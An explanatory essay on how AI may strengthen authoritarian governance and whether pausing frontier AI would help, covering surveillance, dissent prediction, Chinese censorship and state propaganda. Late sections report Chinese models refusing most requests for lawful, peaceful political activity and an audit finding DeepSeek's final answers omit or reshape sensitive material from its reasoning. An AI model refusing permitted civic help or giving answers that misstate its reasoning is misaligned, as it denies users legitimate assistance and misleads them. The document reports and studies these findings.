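# How AI could strengthen authoritarian governance, and whether pausing frontier development helps

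## What authoritarian rulers depend on, and what pausing AI would mean

Authoritarian governance is rule by people whom voters cannot remove through fair elections and whom independent courts, journalists and parliaments cannot restrain. The term covers whole states and also some practices inside democracies, such as police surveillance of opposition politicians that no judge reviews. Holding power takes a great deal of labour, because people have to listen to calls, read posts, identify troublemakers and make arrests. Artificial intelligence (AI) software that does part of this work changes what a ruler needs from other people. Some of those who fear the result want companies to stop or slow the development of the most capable AI models. Others reply that whoever stops first gives the advantage to less scrupulous governments.

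### Two dangers for a ruler

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik says dictators face two problems. The population, which has no share in power, may revolt against those who do, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control. Dictators also rarely have enough resources to govern alone, so they have to keep a circle of party figures, generals, security chiefs and business allies loyal. Svolik calls this the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Bargains within the circle are fragile because no independent authority can hold either side to its promises, and either side can always resort to violence to settle a dispute.

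Svolik's figures suggest that authoritarian rulers face more danger from their inner circle than from the public. He identified all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, 20 were assassinated, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out natural deaths and orderly successions. It also records who removed the leader rather than why, so a general who turned on his president because of mass protests would presumably count as an insider.

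Romania's Communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, faced both dangers in December 1989. After riots in Timișoara, the government called a rally in Bucharest so that he could condemn the rioters. The crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within days he was executed after a summary military trial. The uprising would probably have failed if the soldiers had kept shooting.

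Rulers can answer discontent with favours or force, and many use both. Bashar al-Asad's government raised public salaries and heating-oil subsidies before protests reached Syria in 2011, and within weeks of their arrival it was arresting activists and firing on demonstrators. Relying on force creates what Svolik calls a moral hazard, because the weapons and organisation that let soldiers crush an opposition also let them turn on the ruler. Soldiers who know that a regime cannot survive without them can demand privileges in return for their support. Egypt's army controls a large group of businesses, and the Honduran army won control of its own budget and appointments after it brought a president to power in 1954. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had himself ousted his predecessor, kept his army small and poorly equipped. If machines could do the work of soldiers and informers, a ruler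 would have to share power with fewer people.

### What fear hides from the ruler

Repression also makes it hard for a ruler to find out who opposes him. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) illustrates this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every available prize, and Nero, who had no way to tell admiration from fear, concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

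Nero's audience was engaging in what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which means expressing a political preference in public that differs from the one held in private. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) models how people choose which side to support publicly. In its model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand against the discomfort of betraying their convictions. Hopes for a better government don't affect the choice, because nobody expects to change the outcome alone. Siding with the opposition becomes more attractive as the opposition grows, so each person has a tipping point, and those who most dislike the government reach theirs soonest.

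For example, suppose ten citizens all dislike their government. One will protest alone. Two more will join once they see two others protesting, a fourth needs to see three, a fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first person protests, and the regime looks secure. But if one of the two who needed to see two protesters becomes slightly bolder and needs to see only one, that person joins. There are then two protesters, so the third person joins, then the fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting. Private opinion has hardly changed, and a ruler who had counted protesters the day before would have learned almost nothing about this risk.

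Kuran thinks this is why major revolutions surprise even people with every reason to see them coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found the country to be an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

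Surprises like these fit the theory, but they do not measure how much people hide. *In search of self-censorship* describes the evidence on this from authoritarian systems as limited. The evidence is also mixed. Researchers in China found that answers to sensitive and harmless questions about the regime diverged after a local political purge, a sign that people had become more guarded. In Russia, a list experiment found that Vladimir Putin's approval ratings were largely sincere. In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so no individual reveals a view on the sensitive one. How much people conceal their views probably varies a good deal between countries, and within one country over time.

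Does ignorance then make a repressive ruler less safe? Wintrobe argued that it does: the more power a dictator has, the less he hears and the more he has to fear. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, put the argument into a formal model and found it only partly right. In the model a ruler is popular with probability $p$. A popular ruler always hears cheering. An unpopular one hears it anyway with probability $q$, which rises with repression, because frightened people cheer too. After the cheering, ruler and opposition alike should put the chance that he is popular at

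$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If a ruler initially has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, cheering raises that estimate to 87 per cent under light repression ($q = 0.1$), but only to 43 per cent under heavy repression ($q = 0.9$). Cheering under heavy repression therefore provides almost no information about whether the ruler is popular.

The ruler must then decide whether to mobilise the security forces in advance. In the model, mobilising always defeats a challenge but costs something, though less in a more repressive state, where the forces are already on the payroll. When repression is light, both the ruler and the opposition can believe the cheers, so the opposition stays at home. A very repressive ruler ignores the cheers and mobilises every time. The ruler at risk is moderately repressive and had doubtful popularity from the start. He gambles that the cheers are real and, like Ceaușescu,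 sometimes loses. A ruler with a large and cheap enough apparatus of repression can therefore survive without knowing whether the public supports him. Gehlbach and his co-authors assume, rather than measure, that fear keeps people from expressing their real opinions. They also assume that the security forces obey, which Romania's army stopped doing.

AI might help an authoritarian ruler by revealing what people really think, or by making mobilisation so easy that he doesn't need to know. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI will reveal what people think. They argue that a system trained on the behaviour of frightened people learns from evasive, censored and manipulated signals, so it hides the ruler's ignorance without reducing it.

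### Frontier models and the chips behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can translate a letter, write software, summarise a thousand intercepted messages or carry out a long task on a computer by itself. Developers build one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly correcting them until the model performs well.

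The corrections take so much arithmetic that only organisations with very large stocks of specialised chips can do them. This computing power, known as compute, also limits how many copies of a finished model can run at once, which matters to a government that wants to read everyone's messages. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient" of frontier development and argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. Like other developers, Anthropic has a commercial stake in how governments treat frontier models and foreign competitors, and so does its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essays are prominent in the debate. Compute also matters to people who design pauses because governments can count chips and stop them at a border, which they can hardly do with ideas or code.

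As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all US companies. The leading laboratories also have stronger, unreleased models. Chinese companies are some months behind and make the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A pause could not recall the copies people have already downloaded. The field has widened since early 2025, when Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that three to five US companies could build models at or near the frontier and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them.

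### The 2023 letter, and four proposals that share a name

The public debate about pausing frontier AI development dates from 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of compute, and institutions able to cope with the disruption that AI would cause, "especially to democracy". Nine days later,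 the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies carried on. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, because their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

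The request also had little support among people who thought AI might destroy the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a debate among such people later in 2023, reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause. Most participants expected companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might arrive in one jump when it ended, and the developers who cared most about safety would be the most likely to comply.

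Much of the confusion since then comes from using "pause" for proposals that differ in who stops, and even in whether anyone stops.

In a unilateral pause, one company, country or group of countries stops developing more capable models while others remain free to continue. A single company could do this tomorrow. In a more careful version, which *Pause For Thought* calls a surgical pause, the front-runner uses up its lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of a rival's. With a two-year lead, it could stop for just under two years and still be ahead at the end. Ideally, it would stop right before models become dangerous, but nobody may know when that is or how long the lead is.

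A coordinated pause among democracies would remove the pressure that companies in those countries put on one another, but companies in China could continue. The group would still be pausing unilaterally, and how long it could safely do so would still depend on its lead over developers outside it.

A verified international halt would bind the rival powers too. Each would need a way to check that the others were complying. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed on the outline: governments would ban models above a certain amount of training compute, monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes part of this system without calling for a halt. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems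 and restrict them where necessary. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence goes further in one respect by setting no end date. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for it.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Amodei (2026) proposes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and says explicitly that training would continue. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

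By these definitions, the 2023 letter called for a short international halt. It named verification as a condition but gave no method for it, and a pause that only the willing obeyed would have been unilateral. That difference matters for authoritarian rule because a person can believe that AI strengthens dictators and still oppose a pause, on the grounds that the dictators' own developers would keep working. Whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule is therefore a separate question from whether a pause would make that outcome more or less likely.

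## Surveillance and the prediction of dissent

Police can use AI to identify people or to predict what they will do, and it is much better at identification. Identifying someone means comparing a face in a crowd with a photograph on file. Predicting dissent means searching a whole population, with no suspect in mind, for people who may cause trouble later. Anastasopoulos and Lian think prediction on that scale will always fail, but they accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule by recognising known individuals in controlled settings and sorting leads for human investigators. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone. He won a privacy case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, after Russia had stopped recognising the court.

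Police forces already use tools for both surveillance and the prediction of dissent. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a survey of AI systems in use, classifies number-plate readers and vans with facial recognition as surveillance. It links "anticipatory repression" to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Chinese police use in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live.

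### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful study of whether AI helps a government suppress unrest concerns facial recognition in China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands, such as for a change of policy, or threats, such as to boycott something. The researchers also took 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from a finance ministry database. They picked out those won by any of the 7,837 Chinese makers of facial-recognition AI they had identified, and separated police and other security buyers from hospitals, schools and public banks. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

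One study found that security agencies bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police departments that had bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This fits the idea that AI lets a ruler manage with fewer people.

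This buying pattern makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. Police buy it where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look useless even if it helped. Beraja and his co-authors used the weather to get around this. When unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather variables and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local incidents. Police cannot control the weather, so the authors could ask whether equally favourable conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. Their main estimate, leaving out the terms that account for other differences between places and periods, is

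$$\text{unrest} = 0.918\,W - 0.227\,(W \times A) + \dots$$

$W$ is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and $A$ is how much facial-recognition AI the security agencies have accumulated, both in standard deviations from the average. With an average stock of AI ($A = 0$), a one-unit rise in $W$ adds 0.918 standard deviations of unrest. With a stock one standard deviation larger, it adds 0.691, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half for AI and high-resolution cameras combined. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that the reduction depends more on facial recognition than on filming.

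AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies did not have the same effect, which is evidence against the explanation that competent local governments both buy new technology and have calmer populations. Past unrest also did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather. Censorship could distort the count if local officials with more AI kept more incidents out of the news. The authors think this unlikely because Chinese censors have generally not suppressed news of local unrest, and because protests, demands and threats gave similar results despite differing in political sensitivity.

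The estimate is still less certain than the number of checks suggests. In the main version it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it reaches the usual 5 per cent level when the analysis adjusts for differences in population. The weather varies by chance, but police forces do not buy AI at random. A force that buys facial recognition after a riot may also recruit informers or press officials to settle the grievance, and the study cannot rule out every change of that kind. A moderate effect seems likely, but its true size could easily be some way above or below a quarter.

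The finding is also compatible with rising protest, since protest might have risen more without facial recognition. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept growing as surveillance has spread. They think surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously but does nothing about unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water.

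*AI-tocracy* also found that repression helps the AI industry. The study followed firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with recent, above-median unrest. Two years later, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and about half of the additional products were for commercial customers. Firms whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with similar unrest gained less. This is probably because police contracts give firms money and large amounts of data that they can reuse in other products. So unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help firms improve it, and the improved AI helps contain later unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They acknowledge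 that most of the new products were small advances.

None of this shows that AI can predict who will become a dissident. Facial recognition could have reduced unrest by helping police spot new faces at a protest or follow people they already suspected, or by making others afraid to join.

### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts dissent gives each person a probability of being a threat, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the police act. A lower threshold wrongly flags more people as threats (false positives), while a higher one misses more real threats (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that it leads to "threshold whiplash", in which a government flags too many people, raises the threshold when people get angry, and lowers it again when it feels threatened.

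Their main example is the health code that Chinese cities introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. The New York Times' *In Coronavirus Fight, China Gives Citizens a Color Code, With Red Flags* (2020) describes the first version, which began in Hangzhou in February 2020. A phone app showed green for people who could move freely, yellow for those who might have to stay home for a week, and red for a two-week quarantine. It also sent users' locations to a server through a piece of code whose name referred to the police. Within two weeks, more than 50 million people in Zhejiang, the surrounding province, had signed up. Officials said 98.2 per cent of codes were green, so nearly a million were yellow or red. Two days later, the World Health Organization (2020) reported that the province had had 1,205 confirmed cases since the outbreak began.

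For every confirmed case, therefore, hundreds of people had a yellow or red code. These codes marked possible exposure, such as a visit to a badly affected area, so most were not necessarily mistakes. But some people could not find out why the app had restricted them. One man's code turned red the day before he was due to travel back to work in Hangzhou, and he could find no clear way to turn it green. The city's government admitted that the algorithm was imperfect, according to South China Morning Post's *How big data is dividing the public in China's coronavirus fight*. A woman whose code had been red for a day without explanation still told The New York Times that the system made sense during an epidemic, though not indefinitely.

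Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such grievances accumulated until November 2022, when protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of Covid rules, while police kept detaining some of the protesters. This is a good example of a government tightening and then retreating, but weak evidence that prediction errors caused the retreat. People were angry about the lockdowns themselves, and a perfectly accurate health code would still have confined millions of them. The strained economy was another possible reason for the retreat.

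The Henan bank affair of 2022 fits the theory even less well. In April, four rural banks in the province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings, and depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. In June, their health codes began turning red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that officials gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of whom were already in the city. After the story made national headlines, the authorities punished five officials. The codes turned red again in July. The city's data bureau blamed a system upgrade, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*.

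Officials blocked everyone on a list of bank customers; no algorithm had predicted that these people would protest. The affair damaged trust in the health code, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, but the red codes partly worked as a way to stop known people from travelling. Patricia Thornton writes in *China Leadership Monitor* that they kept many depositors away from a protest where police and men in white shirts beat many of those who attended.

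### Ten threats among a million people

The better argument against prediction is that when threats are rare, even an accurate system mostly flags people who are not threats. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly flags 99 per cent of the threats and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 10 real threats, along with 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in every thousand people it flags is a threat.

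The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the trait the system is looking for. If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of threats that the system catches and $f$ the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flagged people who are real threats is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is 0.001 per cent, so even a small $f$ produces far more false alarms than true ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this. But the formula also shows what happens if better AI reduces the false-positive rate and still catches 99 per cent of threats:

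| False-positive rate | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | about 10 | about 1 | 91% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the police have 110 people to investigate, which is an ordinary workload. At 0.0001 per cent, nearly everyone flagged is a real threat. The rarity of dissidents therefore doesn't make accurate prediction mathematically impossible. Accurate prediction would be impossible only if something kept the false-positive rate from falling that low.

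Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest two such obstacles. One is that officials and frightened citizens corrupt the data that a system learns from. The other is that people who know which words or movements attract attention adapt by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. But evasion has drawbacks, and it can itself attract attention. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found that officials in Xinjiang detained people for reasons that included repeatedly switching off their phones.

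Kuran's account of how revolutions start points to a deeper obstacle to prediction. In the earlier example of ten discontented citizens, nine would protest only after seeing others do so. The day before the protest, they had done nothing unusual, and some may not have known how they would react. An AI system might learn from their records that they were unhappy. But even a better system could not find in those records a decision they had not yet made, because whether they protested would depend on events that had not yet happened.

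Police would also struggle to confirm that they had reached a rate as low as 0.0001 per cent. They would need to test the system on millions of people whose intentions they already knew, and ten real threats per million would give it very few examples to learn from. So Anastasopoulos and Lian are probably right that better AI won't pick out future dissidents from a whole population with near-perfect accuracy. But their arithmetic doesn't rule out a large reduction in false alarms, and a hundredfold fall would matter a great deal to the police.

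Police can also raise the share of correct alarms by screening fewer people. Suppose the same ten threats are among 1,000 people whom facial recognition identified at an earlier protest. With the original 99 per cent accuracy, the system flags about 10 threats and about 10 innocent people, so half of its alarms are correct. Accurate identification can therefore make a mediocre prediction system useful, but only against people who have already drawn attention to themselves.

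### Whether a ruler minds false alarms

The calibration dilemma assumes that harming innocent people also harms the regime. Xinjiang is the clearest case against that assumption. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained secret bulletins about police use of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform there. The system combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and other sources to produce lists of suspicious people. In one week of June 2017 it produced 24,412 names. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to internment camps, formally arrested another 706 and put a further 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated and described the camps as vocational training centres that had ended terrorism in the region.

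Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and concluded that the vast majority had done nothing unlawful or violent. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about a tenth of cases, but did not accuse those detainees of violence. Others were listed for studying the Quran without permission, or simply for being young and untrustworthy. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

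By the standards of a court, almost all of these were false positives. But the government treated religious practice and foreign contacts as threats in themselves, so it may not have seen them as mistakes. Under such a broad definition, threats are no longer rare, and the base-rate problem largely disappears. An official also told Human Rights Watch that local authorities had arrest quotas and began detaining people almost at random to meet them. Officials under that pressure would have had little reason to want a more accurate system.

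False alarms do not necessarily weaken deterrence either. Deterrence depends on how much dissent raises a person's risk of punishment. In the million-person example, the system flags 99 per cent of dissidents and 1 per cent of other people, so dissent raises the risk by 98 percentage points, however rare dissidents are. A system whose alarms are wrong 999 times out of 1,000 can therefore still frighten people into obedience, provided the police act on every alarm.

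The effect weakens as more innocent people suffer. ICIJ reports that police in some southern Xinjiang villages had orders to round up nearly 40 per cent of adults. People who may be detained even if they obey have less reason to obey. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was deliberate because uncertainty about what is safe creates fear. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect anger instead. Both can happen, and much depends on who is targeted. The Chinese government could intern a closely guarded minority with little risk of protest elsewhere, but it punished its own officials when bank customers in Henan attracted national sympathy.

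More formal work also gives reason to doubt that errors will stop a determined ruler. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) models a government that represses opponents before they can act. In that model, technological progress may strengthen authoritarian control even though it also helps opponents organise.

### Cheaper checks

When false alarms matter to a regime, it can check them before acting. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that human checks create a bottleneck and give up the speed that made AI attractive. The official in Xinjiang described this bottleneck, saying that staff could not finish their verification tasks if they did them seriously, so they asked villagers leading questions and filled in the form.

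Language models could relieve part of that bottleneck. Suppose a model reads the messages of the 10,010 people flagged in the original example. It is also 99 per cent accurate in both directions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's. It would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people and keep nearly all of the ten threats. If a human investigation takes one working day, one officer could investigate the remaining people in about 110 working days, whereas investigating everyone originally flagged would take more than 40 officers a year. The police could then lower the first system's threshold to miss fewer threats, though they would still have to trade missed threats against false alarms.

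This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two systems' mistakes are unrelated. If the first system flags a woman for calling her sister abroad, and the language model also treats foreign calls as suspicious, the second check adds nothing. If the model repeats half of the first system's mistakes, about 5,000 innocent people remain on the list. The check is most useful when the model can read something new, such as private conversations in which people speak honestly. A language model also cannot visit a farm to see whether someone has been working there, which was the sort of task that officials in Xinjiang were skipping.

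### Iran's cameras and the panopticon bluff

Surveillance can also change behaviour when nobody is watching. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a round prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could see any inmate at any moment. The inmates could not tell when he was looking, so they had to behave as if he always was. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments gain a similar advantage by exaggerating what AI can do, which they call the panopticon bluff. Citizens censor themselves because they might be watched, at little cost to the state. The bluff is risky for the ruler because visible failures can expose it and obedient citizens may have been hiding their anger.

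Such a bluff can fail, as it did in Iran. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the law requiring them to cover their hair. Women continued to appear in public with their hair uncovered. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

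The cameras failed because too many people were disobeying at once for the threat of punishment to stop them. In Kuran's terms, each person who took part made it safer for the next. Base rates and false positives had little to do with the failure, since women without head coverings were neither rare nor hard to recognise. Identifying every face in a crowd of thousands doesn't help much if the police can arrest only a few hundred people. Lian (2026) adds in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that the people who make the arrests can shirk or disobey.

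Identifying protesters becomes more useful after the crowd has gone home, when the police can look for them one at a time. In October 2026 the Iranian authorities were still pursuing protesters, and Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) called the campaign the start of a new era of repression.

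## Censorship, propaganda and what rulers can know

Arrests deal with people who have already protested, while censorship can stop others from finding out that they did. In Kuran's account, most people join a protest only after seeing others do so. A government that hides the first few protesters may therefore prevent a large protest without changing anyone's opinion. But by deleting what people say and teaching them not to say it, the government also loses information it could have used.

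### From a state order to a deleted post

Chinese state bodies send social media companies directives listing new keywords to remove, as China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026) describes. In *The party's AI* (2025), Ryan, Allen and colleagues used procurement documents, corporate filings and job advertisements to work out what happens after the companies receive these directives. They wrote the report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute with money from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group.

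Software first checks each post, including any text in pictures and any recorded speech, against lists of banned words. An AI system then estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. Depending on the result, the platform blocks the post, limits its spread or sends it to a human reviewer. Reviewers handle satire, coded language and anything else that depends on context. Baidu, which sells such a system to other companies, uses the reviewers' decisions to train its models further. Platforms can also leave a post up but rank it so low that hardly anyone sees it, while promoting what officials call "positive energy".

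The filters also apply to private messages. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and lifespans of 150 years. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the user's computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

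AI now does much of this work, but the companies still need people. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for censorship jobs and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a strong sense of what might become news. More than 3,000 recruitment firms supplied such staff in 2025, according to Open Technology Fund research they cite. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the need for human reviewers. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, thinks it is unclear whether AI has made China's public security system much cheaper overall.

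### China's rules for algorithms and chatbots

Since March 2022, Chinese regulations have required any platform that personalises recommendations to make its algorithms "adhere to mainstream values". Rules from 2023 cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Companies must register their algorithms with the authorities and pass a security assessment, which lets the government block a politically unacceptable model before the public can use it.

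A national standard issued in 2025 sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers must reject any training data source if more than 5 per cent of its material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each dataset by hand, and at least 96 per cent of those must be acceptable. Before release, they test the model with questions covering 31 categories of risk. The model must decline at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, but fewer than 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

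But the list of things to refuse is long. A Fudan University laboratory and a Chinese standards institute published a set of test questions to go with the standard. In it, they class "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" and a question about how citizens can legally criticise government policy as violations of socialist values.

### What Chinese models refuse

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether models follow the same political priorities as China's older censorship. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. Only the city names and the word for the government differed between versions. In English, four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests about China, 24 per cent of those about the foreign democracy and 29 per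 cent of those about the invented country. One of them, Kimi, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the Chinese version and pointed the user to official channels.

The researchers also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it only expressed an opinion or involved organising other people. The four Chinese models refused these shares of the requests, averaged over the three settings:

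| | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% | 54% |
| Opposes the government | 42% | 66% |

Whether a request involved organising people affected the models' refusals more than whether it opposed the government. The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help someone criticise it. Earlier research found a similar pattern among human censors in China, who left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

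The models refused 42 per cent of requests that merely criticise a government, which still looks broader than the older practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because the authorities punish them only for refusing too little, though their experiment can't establish the cause. The published test questions suggest a simpler explanation, that the official tests class advice on lawful criticism as unsafe. If so, the models may be doing roughly what the authorities want.

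These results are stronger evidence of a pattern within Chinese models than of a difference between countries. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China (23 per cent, against none for the foreign democracy), and the difference between Chinese and American models on political and other harmful requests was not statistically significant. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions across these models, mostly tailored to the audience in the developer's own country.

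Counting refusals can also miss a lot of censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about the foreign democracy shrank by 42 percentage points. But the models evaded 23 per cent of the political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, also found few outright refusals, but sensitive material in the model's written reasoning was often missing from its final answer or presented there in a way closer to the official view.

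Some of this censorship remains when a Chinese model is used abroad. Ryan and colleagues showed several models 160 politically sensitive images, such as photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and harmless images for comparison. Alibaba's Qwen responded to fewer than 30 per cent of the sensitive images through Alibaba's international service. Through an American host, it responded to 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in traditional Chinese. Most of the blocking therefore came from filters around the model, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid. The remaining refusals probably came from the model's parameters, which are included in every copy. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model also passes to other models trained on its output.

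### Fake accounts and monitoring tools

Much of what outsiders know about how governments use language models for propaganda comes from OpenAI, which sees what people type into ChatGPT. The most detailed case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

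The user's other reports described 300 people in one province running "cyber special operations", and tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm these claims, but its investigators found posts with the campaign's unusual hashtag, and hardly anyone had seen them. By the user's count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150, or 0.3 per cent, had received over 300 shares or comments.

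A Russian network in the same report shows why generating text easily doesn't guarantee an audience. One ChatGPT prompt produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on different accounts. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827.

Harassment doesn't need a large audience, though. The Chinese user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, and OpenAI found matching posts. The user also wrote that police made false accusations to critics' employers and landlords. A few hundred staff with tools that write and translate quickly could make life miserable for many people, even if they persuade nobody.

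The evidence on monitoring is thinner. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would check travel bookings against police records and warn of trips by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI does not know whether anyone built the system. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese government is paying for language models that can track public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because companies have little commercial reason to build good models for these languages.

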